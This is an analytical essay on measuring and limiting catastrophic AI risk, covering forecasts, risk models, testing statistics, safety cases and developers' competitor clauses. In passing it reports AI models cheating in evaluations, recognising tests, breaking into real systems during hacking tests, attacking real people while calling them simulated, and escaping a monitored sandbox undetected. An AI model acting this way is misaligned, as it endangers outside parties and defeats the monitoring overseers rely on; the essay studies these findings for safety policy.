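| Institute's expert panel | AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
| Four AI models | AI is the immediate cause of a disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 |
| Institute's expert panel | An AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 |
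| MIT's experts | For example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms | At least 10% by 2030 for each of 18 types of risk |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25%, with no clear date |

The institute describes Amodei's figure as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But when Amodei gave the figure at an Axios event, he described it as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could also include a lasting dictatorship that kills few people.

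Changing only the minimum severity that counts as a catastrophe can change a forecast greatly. For 2050, the institute's panel gave a 2% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and a 62% chance of one that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The panel's estimates also depended on how fast AI improves. Its median estimate of the chance of the larger disaster by 2030 was 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

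All these figures exceed the limit of 1 in 10,000 used in earlier examples. But they cover all the AI in the world, so a regulator or company can't use them to decide whether a particular model may be released. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* is more useful for this because it ties a forecast to particular abilities. The median expert in that study put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to about 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. A company could use this estimate to set a capability threshold, but it would still have to work out how much of the increase its own model causes.

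### What a good forecasting record shows

AI models now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin so small that chance could easily explain it. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional questions.

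Forecasts of rare catastrophes are especially hard to check against outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and another gives it 3%. If none occurs by then, the first will have given that outcome a 99.7% chance and the second 97%. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should raise the probability that the first was right only from 50% to 50.7%, even though the two forecasts differed tenfold.

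Ordinary scoring has the same weakness. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. If the true chance is 0.3%, a forecaster who says 3% scores on average about 0.0007 points per question worse than one who says 0.3%. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still be wrong by a factor of ten about rare events.

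Agreement between forecasters is weak evidence too. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which summarises an earlier tournament, reports that people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biology and nuclear weapons. Few changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. This suggests that a general outlook on danger influenced many of the estimates. The four AI models on the dashboard probably share much of their training data, so they don't provide four independent estimates.

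Forecasters can build a more relevant track record by predicting smaller events that happen every year. The institute's panel expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. Scoring such forecasts can show who understands how criminals use AI, but not who is right about a pandemic.

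### Building up the risk from its parts

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. For each kind, they multiplied four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

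Their most detailed exercise concerned ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. It had four steps:

1. They estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help, using reports of past attacks and a review by a cybersecurity expert.
2. They divided the attack into stages, such as breaking in and moving through the network. The attacker has to complete every stage, so they multiplied the chances of success, each one conditional on success at the stage before.
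3. Nine experts estimated how the factors would change if an AI model could solve particular hacking tasks. For each factor, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them.
4. A computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. It repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible results.

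The next table applies the method to invented numbers. The average in each row is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6, the formula for the curve that Murray and colleagues fitted to counts and damage. (They used a related curve for probabilities.)

| Factor | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 100 | 300 | 125 |
| Attacks per group per year | 5 | 10 | 30 | 12.5 |
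| Chance that an attack succeeds | 2% | 5% | 15% | 6.2% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | $2 million | $0.7 million |
| Yearly damage | $1 million | $25 million | $2.7 billion | $67 million |

No single range in the table looks unreasonable, but the highest total is 2,700 times the lowest. If the factors vary independently, the average total is almost three times the best guess, because each range extends further above its best guess than below it.

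In the real exercise, a minority of very high values also determined the experts' average for total damage, which lay above the middle half of the results. Murray and colleagues also collected estimates from five simulated experts, all run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Their estimates of the numbers of attackers, attacks and dollars, which no test of an AI model can measure, were up to 70% lower than the human ones. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

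The simulated experts estimated that the best AI models of 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated risk fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts used narrower and more symmetrical ranges than they had for a world without AI. In the invented example, symmetrical ranges would cut the average from $67 million to $25 million without changing anyone's best guess. The shape of the ranges could therefore determine whether a company meets an expected-harm limit.

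Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The figures are also out of date, since the highest level of ability in the study was that of a model able to solve every task in two hacking benchmarks, and OpenAI's Astra may already be past that level.

Their results suit an expected-harm limit better than a probability limit, because they describe uncertainty about the average damage per year. Suppose criminals carry out 20,000 thefts of $100,000 each, or a single attack that costs $2 billion. Either would add the same amount to the average, but only the single attack would exceed California's severity floor. To apply a probability limit, a company would have to estimate both the average damage and how damage varies between incidents.

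### The rule of three

Testing seems to avoid these disagreements. A company can run a model many times, count the failures and calculate how high the failure rate could be. If every trial is independent and fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find a 95% upper bound on p, set this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

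p ≈ 3 / n.

Under the statistical rule of three, n trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the true failure rate, because a higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. A company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 10,000, and about 3 million for 1 in a million. If one trial failed, the company would need about 4.7 million trials to support the 1 in a million limit.

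In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, which is reassuring. But even if a model showed no sabotage in 1,000 runs, for example, its true rate could still be 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a company that used the model for a million similar tasks could face 3,000 cases.

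A failure rate also depends on which trials are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, a rate of 1 in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four incidents, a rate of 1 in 120 million. Many of those transcripts came from ordinary training and tests in which the model couldn't reach the internet, so they are weak evidence of what a model does when it can.

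### Where the assumptions break

The rule of three requires trials that resemble real use. Random trials don't resemble use by attackers, who search for failures. Suppose one request in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who tried three million random requests would almost certainly find no failures, and would correctly report a failure rate below 1 in a million for random requests. An attacker who finds a request that works can use it every time and share it with others.

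According to the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could bypass the safeguards on every system they tried. The time they needed to find a general method rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The effort needed to break a safeguard is a more useful measure of protection against a determined attacker than the share of random requests that get through.

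Testers may also miss some of what a model can do. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1 of every 100 attempts. A tester who tries ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries 500 times has a 99% chance of at least one. Better instructions or software tools could raise the success rate after the test. Tests can also overstate a model's abilities, because a model can pass by exploiting a flaw in the test. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

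A harder problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

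Suppose a model recognises 96% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 4% of trials provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so 3 million clean trials would count as 120,000, and the upper bound would rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 40,000. The company would need 75 million clean trials to get back to 1 in a million. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would be enough.

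That calculation assumes the worst about how a model behaves when it suspects a test, but such a model may behave exactly as it would otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found signs that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the failure rate for test awareness.

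Models also make the opposite mistake, treating real situations as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Testers therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real.

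### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful calculation can contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why this matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. The theory behind the calculation could be false, the model could leave something out, or someone could make an arithmetical error. The full probability of a catastrophe is therefore

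P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed),

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the argument.

Suppose a company calculates a risk of 1 in a million. Reviewers think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The full probability is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011,

or about 1 in 91,000, which is 11 times the company's figure. If the company refined its calculation and got 1 in a billion, the full probability would still be about 1 in 100,000. Almost all of the risk now comes from the possibility of a mistake, and a smaller result does nothing to reduce that.

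A second argument helps if it can fail only for reasons unrelated to the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the contribution from mistakes falls to 1 in 10 million. In AI safety, however, two arguments often rely on the same tests or monitoring software, so one error could invalidate both.

The method's weak point is that it needs an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. Nobody can calculate that risk from the argument itself, and a critic could make almost any activity look dangerous by choosing a high figure. A defender of a particle collider could reply that there was little reason to expect a disaster. That reply is less persuasive for AI, because the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.3%.

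A 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate either. In all four incidents that Anthropic examined, the company had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search for such incidents missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. An argument that these tests were safe because the models could not reach outside systems would have been wrong, however carefully someone had calculated the remaining risk.

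### The incentive to report a low number

When a risk estimate multiplies many factors, a company that wants a low result can understate each one. If it sets each of five factors 30% too low, the result is about one-sixth of what it should be. A true risk of 1 in 2,000 would be estimated at about 1 in 12,000, which is within a limit of 1 in 10,000. The company could do this without lying, because each of the five values could fall well within the range that experts consider plausible.

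Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the parts of an estimate lets experts find where they disagree. Mowshowitz, for example, could identify where he disagreed with Anthropic's ranges for novel biological weapons. Avoiding numbers also doesn't remove a company's incentive to reassure, since it has the same reason to choose a reassuring word as a reassuring number.

Publishing the parts helps only if critics can examine the evidence and report what they find. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But the public might never learn of a critical review that a company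 vetoed. The reviewers expect different terms for future work.

A regulator could also require companies to make predictions it can check within months. Suppose a company's risk estimate assumes that 50 people a year will seek a model's help with a biological weapon. If the company's records show 500 serious attempts in the first year, the regulator would know, without waiting for a catastrophe, that the assumption was too low by a factor of ten. The regulator would need access to those records.

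### Whether a worst-case claim is easier to check

AISI tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain them, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A single escape is enough to disprove the worst-case claim that the sandbox always holds, but one failure cannot disprove a claim that the risk is 1 in a million.

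Proving a worst-case claim is much harder, because even three million trials without a failure don't show that the next one won't fail. A regulator can sometimes check a narrow claim about equipment or access by inspecting the system, for example to see whether a test computer has an internet connection or whether an AI agent holds a password for a power company's network. Such an inspection could have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. But no inspection can establish the maximum number of people that a new pathogen could kill.

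### What a safety case can supply

A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence, because it divides the claim that a risk is acceptable into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments that a developer could use, including that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its safeguards would stop it, and that it would not try.

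Developers can no longer easily show that their best models lack dangerous abilities, which is why they use rule-out triggers. AISI's sandbox results weaken the claim that monitoring will catch a model that misbehaves, at least when the monitor can see only the model's actions. If a model recognises tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence that it would not try to cause harm.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with much of this structure. It described particular routes to harm, explained how the company assessed them and then presented the evidence. Three days later, Anthropic corrected it to make clear that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. A reader might not have noticed how much depended on that distinction in a less structured document.

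Reviewers can also use a safety case to estimate how confident they should be in its conclusion. Suppose the conclusion depends on five independent claims, and reviewers are 95% sure of each. The chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance that at least one is false. If the risk of catastrophe in that event is 1 in 1,000, the possibility of a mistake adds about 1 in 4,300 to the overall risk, so the case can't show that the risk is below a limit of 1 in 10,000. If reviewers were 98% sure of each claim, the added risk would be just below that limit.

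Few claims about frontier models deserve 98% confidence, so a developer would usually do better to add a safeguard that still works when a claim is false. For example, if monitoring might fail, the developer could keep the model on computers with no outside connection. The safety case should also state which findings would overturn each claim, so that the developer has already agreed to reconsider the release if, for instance, a tester gets past the monitoring system.

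## How risk limits add up across models, companies and years

A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of catastrophe could apply to each release, each company or each year, and the total risk to society depends heavily on which of these it is. Industrial regulators usually state the unit, such as a flight-hour or a year at one site. AI companies mostly judge one model or release at a time, and none of the frameworks and laws described so far caps the total risk.

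### The unit of a limit

Suppose ten developers each release two new models and three major updates a year for ten years, or 500 releases in all. This pace is not extreme, since Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, put the gap between model releases at about two months.

The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe during the decade if every developer uses its full allowance and the risks are independent.

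| Unit for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Units in the decade | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each release | 500 | 4.9% |
| Each model, including its updates | 200 | 2.0% |
| Each developer, per year | 100 | 1.0% |
| The whole industry, per year | 10 | 0.1% |
| The whole industry, for the decade | 1 | 0.01% |

The first limit allows almost 500 times as much risk as the last, although both use the same number.

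The percentages come from the formula that Taleb and colleagues apply to repeated risks of ruin. If each of n independent releases has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 0.0001 and n at 500, this is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. When the total is small, it is close to n × p, which here is 5%. To keep the total risk from 500 releases below 1%, a regulator would have to limit the risk from each to about 1 in 50,000. To keep the total below 1 in 10,000, the limit for each would have to be about 1 in 5 million.

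OpenAI applies its *Preparedness Framework* to each new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't address. Letting customers fine-tune an old model can count as a new deployment. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its public models and some internal ones together, which is closer to assessing the developer as a whole.

A limit on each release is convenient because the company already makes a decision then. But a company can increase its total allowance by releasing more often or by splitting one large update into two. A yearly limit on the company prevents this. Every model still in use then takes up part of the allowance each year, including any whose weights the company has published and cannot recall.

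### Shared weaknesses

AI releases are not independent, because developers use similar training methods, tests and monitoring. Fortunately, there is an upper bound that does not require independence. By Markov's inequality, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the expected number of catastrophes, which is the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

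For the 500 releases, the upper bound is 5%. The true figure can't be lower than the largest single probability, 1 in 10,000, and where it falls between the two depends on how the risks are connected.

Suppose the safety of all 500 releases depends on the same argument about monitoring. There is a 99% chance that the argument is sound, in which case each release has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. If the argument is flawed, each has a 1 in 100 chance. The overall risk per release is still about 1 in 10,000, but the results for the decade are different.

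| Over 500 releases | Independent risks | One shared argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one catastrophe | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Chance of two or more | 0.12% | 0.96% |

The shared argument makes it less likely that any catastrophe happens, but makes several catastrophes eight times as likely. If the argument is flawed, the industry can expect five catastrophes. A regulator who limits only the chance of at least one catastrophe would prefer the second column, while one who worries most about the largest total harm might prefer the first. Shared weaknesses also make near misses more informative. If monitoring fails at one company, a regulator has reason to check every company that relies on the same method.

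The upper bound covers only catastrophes that someone has counted. An attacker might use one company's model to design a pathogen and another's to get past a supplier's checks. If each company tests its own model alone, both may leave this attack out of their estimates, and the sum of the published estimates could be lower than the true risk.

### How the three forms combine

Expected harms are the easiest to combine. If Lᵢ is the harm from developer i, then

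E[L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] + … + E[Lₙ],

however the risks are connected. The other measures give only a range unless the regulator knows which failures tend to happen together. In the next table, ten developers each use their full allowance. The last row uses the tail average for the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes.

| Measure | Each developer | All ten together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 20 | 200 |
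| Chance of causing a catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | Between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths in the worst case | 10,000 | Between 10,000 and 100,000 |
| Tail average | 1,000 deaths | Between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths |

The worst case reaches 100,000 deaths only if all ten worst scenarios can happen together, for example because one attacker exploits the same flaw in every model. If each scenario rules out the others, the worst case stays at 10,000.

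Separate probability limits can allow harm to accumulate below the severity floor. If the floor is 1,000 deaths, ten models that are each certain to cause 200 deaths would all comply, even though together they would cause 2,000. To prevent this, a regulator has to limit the total harm as well as the harm from each model.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic's term for residual risk is "absolute risk". Unlike marginal risk, it does not depend on what other developers do. If other developers have a combined probability q of causing a catastrophe, and a new developer has an independent probability p, the new developer raises the total by

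p × (1 − q).

When q is small, the marginal risk is almost the same as the absolute risk. The two differ much more when an attacker can replace one model with another. Suppose ten models would each give a terrorist group the same help, and the group has a 1% chance of success with any of them. Withdrawing one model leaves the chance at 1%, because the group can use another. Each developer can correctly say that its marginal risk is zero, although withdrawing all ten models would remove the risk.

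This reasoning applies mainly to misuse. If a model might escape its developer's control, a careless rival does not reduce that danger and probably adds another. A company that uses a rival's behaviour to justify weaker safeguards should therefore have to show that attackers could use the rival's model instead.

Marginal limits can also loosen over time, because each new model adds to the baseline risk used to judge the next. If total risk starts at 0.1% and each new model may raise it by a tenth of its current level, ten models can bring it to about 0.26%, with the tenth model adding more than twice as much risk as the first.

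### Ten small risks that exceed a limit

Suppose a society accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a catastrophe that kills a million people. Ten developers each add an independent risk of 1 in 5,000, which is well below the limit. Each can also point out that the other nine already create a risk of 0.18%, so its own model adds only 0.02 percentage points. But the total is

1 − (1 − 0.0002)¹⁰ ≈ 0.2%,

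or 1 in 500, which is twice the limit. If one developer closed down, the total would still be 0.18%. To meet the limit, five would have to close or all ten would have to halve their risk.

A cost-benefit test might not solve the problem, because competing models do many of the same jobs and so their benefits overlap. At $10 million per life, each developer causes an expected loss of $2 billion a year. If each also brings $5 billion in benefits, all ten pass. This would be reasonable if the total benefit were $50 billion, against an expected loss of $20 billion. But if the tenth model brings only $1 billion in benefits that the other nine do not already provide, society loses more from it than it gains. A company that counts only its marginal risk should therefore count only its marginal benefit too.

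### The argument for competitor clauses

Competitor clauses let a company's safety commitments depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic attributes its 2026 change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. One of its executives argued that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

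A strict limit on one developer's absolute risk can make society less safe. Suppose a careful developer adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. If it withdraws to meet the limit, its customers move to a careless rival, whose risk rises by 3 in 10,000, so the total rises by 2 in 10,000. But if the rival's risk rose by only 0.5 in 10,000, the withdrawal would reduce the total. The developer has to predict how its rivals and customers would respond, and it has a financial incentive to predict that withdrawing would make things worse.

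Anthropic's policy imposes extra requirements on this kind of reasoning. They apply if the company decides that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. Its Risk Report must then cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment;
- the benefits of keeping its models in use or developing better ones;
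- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, must both approve the report. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

OpenAI's clause applies when a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may change the safeguards it requires for that capability. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share evidence that they are. Even without using the clause, OpenAI considers the risk from other companies' models when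 it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient.

### Criticisms of the clauses

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after the company published it. One weakness is that weak safeguards may be enough to be more protective than a careless rival. If the rival's safeguards stop 50% of attacks and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could lower its own to 51% and still be more protective, but the share of attacks that get through would rise from 5% to 49%. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI could argue that attackers would otherwise use the rival's model. Other companies could then lower their safeguards in response.

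In the GovAI article *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that by dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to the public and governments, whereas a report in which Anthropic acknowledged a high risk but still justified the release would attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments, and argue that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes only collective action can solve the problem.

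But Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably. The old policy also had an escape clause. Its first version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought that keeping this clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They preferred a policy with openly stated conditions.

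That incentive remains under the new policy, because Anthropic can still rely on marginal risk when it decides to proceed, though it now has to explain its reasoning and may need the board's approval. Anthropic also starts by promising less, as Williams and Freund explain. It used to promise strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. Now it will adopt stronger safeguards only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

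Mowshowitz is more critical, noting that Anthropic decides for itself whether it has made a "strong argument" for safety and that nothing in the policy automatically blocks a release. He would require approval from the board and the trust for any substantial increase in capability, whether or not the company relied on marginal risk. He also worries that Anthropic will lose the practical ability to pause if the policy no longer requires it to prepare for a pause.

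Mowshowitz identifies a gap in Anthropic's policy on delaying models. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated research, it promises to delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to delay until its own safeguards match theirs. It makes no promise for the case Mowshowitz considers most likely, in which a close rival has weaker safeguards.

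These promises may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a November 10, 2026 filing for its share offering, said it had met the automated research threshold. Anthropic based this on the progress it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models at that time was low. Once Anthropic has a model that crosses the threshold, or expects one imminently, its promise to delay will depend on whether it thinks a competitor is close behind.

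Anthropic has since slowed down without waiting for its rivals, which weakens the claim that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This does not show that a company could sustain a long pause, or that it would choose one if a careless rival were about to overtake it.

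Neither company's clause limits the total risk. OpenAI's clause at least requires OpenAI to remain safer than the rival, and Anthropic's requires approval from people outside its management. A good clause would include both requirements, but ten companies could all follow it and together still exceed the limit in the earlier example.

### Dividing a risk budget

If a government limits the total risk from all developers, it has to decide how much of that risk each developer may create. The simplest method is to divide the limit equally. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year and ten developers, each gets 1 in 10,000 a year. The officials who certified Concorde did something similar when they divided its permitted accident rate among 100 possible types of failure.

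Equal shares work best when the number of developers is stable. If an eleventh joins, the regulator has to cut every share to 1 in 11,000 or let the total rise. A company might also split itself in two to claim a second share. And a developer with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would leave nine-tenths of its share unused, even if another company needed slightly more than its own share to release a very useful model.

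Tradable permits would let the second company buy the unused share. The regulator could issue 100 permits, each allowing a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. If one developer can remove that much risk for $10 million and another would have to spend $100 million, both gain when the first sells the second a permit at a price between the two. The total risk stays the same, and the reduction costs $90 million less than if the second developer had made it.

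Governments have used this method for air pollution, but factories can measure their emissions. AI developers would have to estimate their risk, and they could save money on permits by estimating it too low. If all ten developers underestimated their risk by a factor of ten, they could hold enough permits to cover their estimates while creating a total risk of 1 in 100. Permits for expected deaths would account for the size of a catastrophe, and the regulator could add them up without knowing how the risks are connected, but expected deaths would be even harder to estimate.

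A regulator could instead allocate the shares itself. It could give more to models with large benefits, reserve some for new companies, and give less to a group of developers that all rely on the same untested safeguard. It would need access to the companies' evidence, authority over every important developer, and enough independence to resist lobbying. Large companies would probably ask for shares based on their current size, which would protect them from competition.

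For now, allocation by a regulator looks more workable than a market, because the regulator can correct a doubtful estimate before granting a share. But the regulator would struggle to check very small shares. If a developer is allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and makes five releases that year, each release can have a risk of about 1 in 50,000. Under the rule of three, the developer would need 150,000 independent trials without a failure to support that figure. The regulator would probably have to turn each share into capability thresholds and required safeguards, as Koessler and colleagues suggest for risk thresholds in general.

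A risk budget for the whole period of AI development also has to be divided over time, although nobody knows how long the period will last. One solution is to allow half of the remaining budget each year. A total budget of 1% would allow 0.5% in the first year and 0.25% in the second, and the total would never exceed 1%. By the tenth year, the allowance would be about 1 in 100,000. This would work only if safety methods improved very quickly, and it would let the first developers use most of the budget when people understood the risks least.

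Governments could also slow development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would pace frontier AI development and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Halving the number of releases would roughly halve the yearly risk if each release were as safe as before. But if companies saved up improvements for fewer, larger releases, each one could be more dangerous, and the yearly risk might fall by much less.

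A national regulator, like a careful company, controls only part of the total risk. If foreign developers had already used the whole global budget of 1 in 1,000, a strict rule would leave domestic companies with no allowance, but stopping those companies would not reduce the foreign risk. Amodei therefore also wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. To share a risk budget, the two countries would have to agree on its size and let each other check how much they had used.
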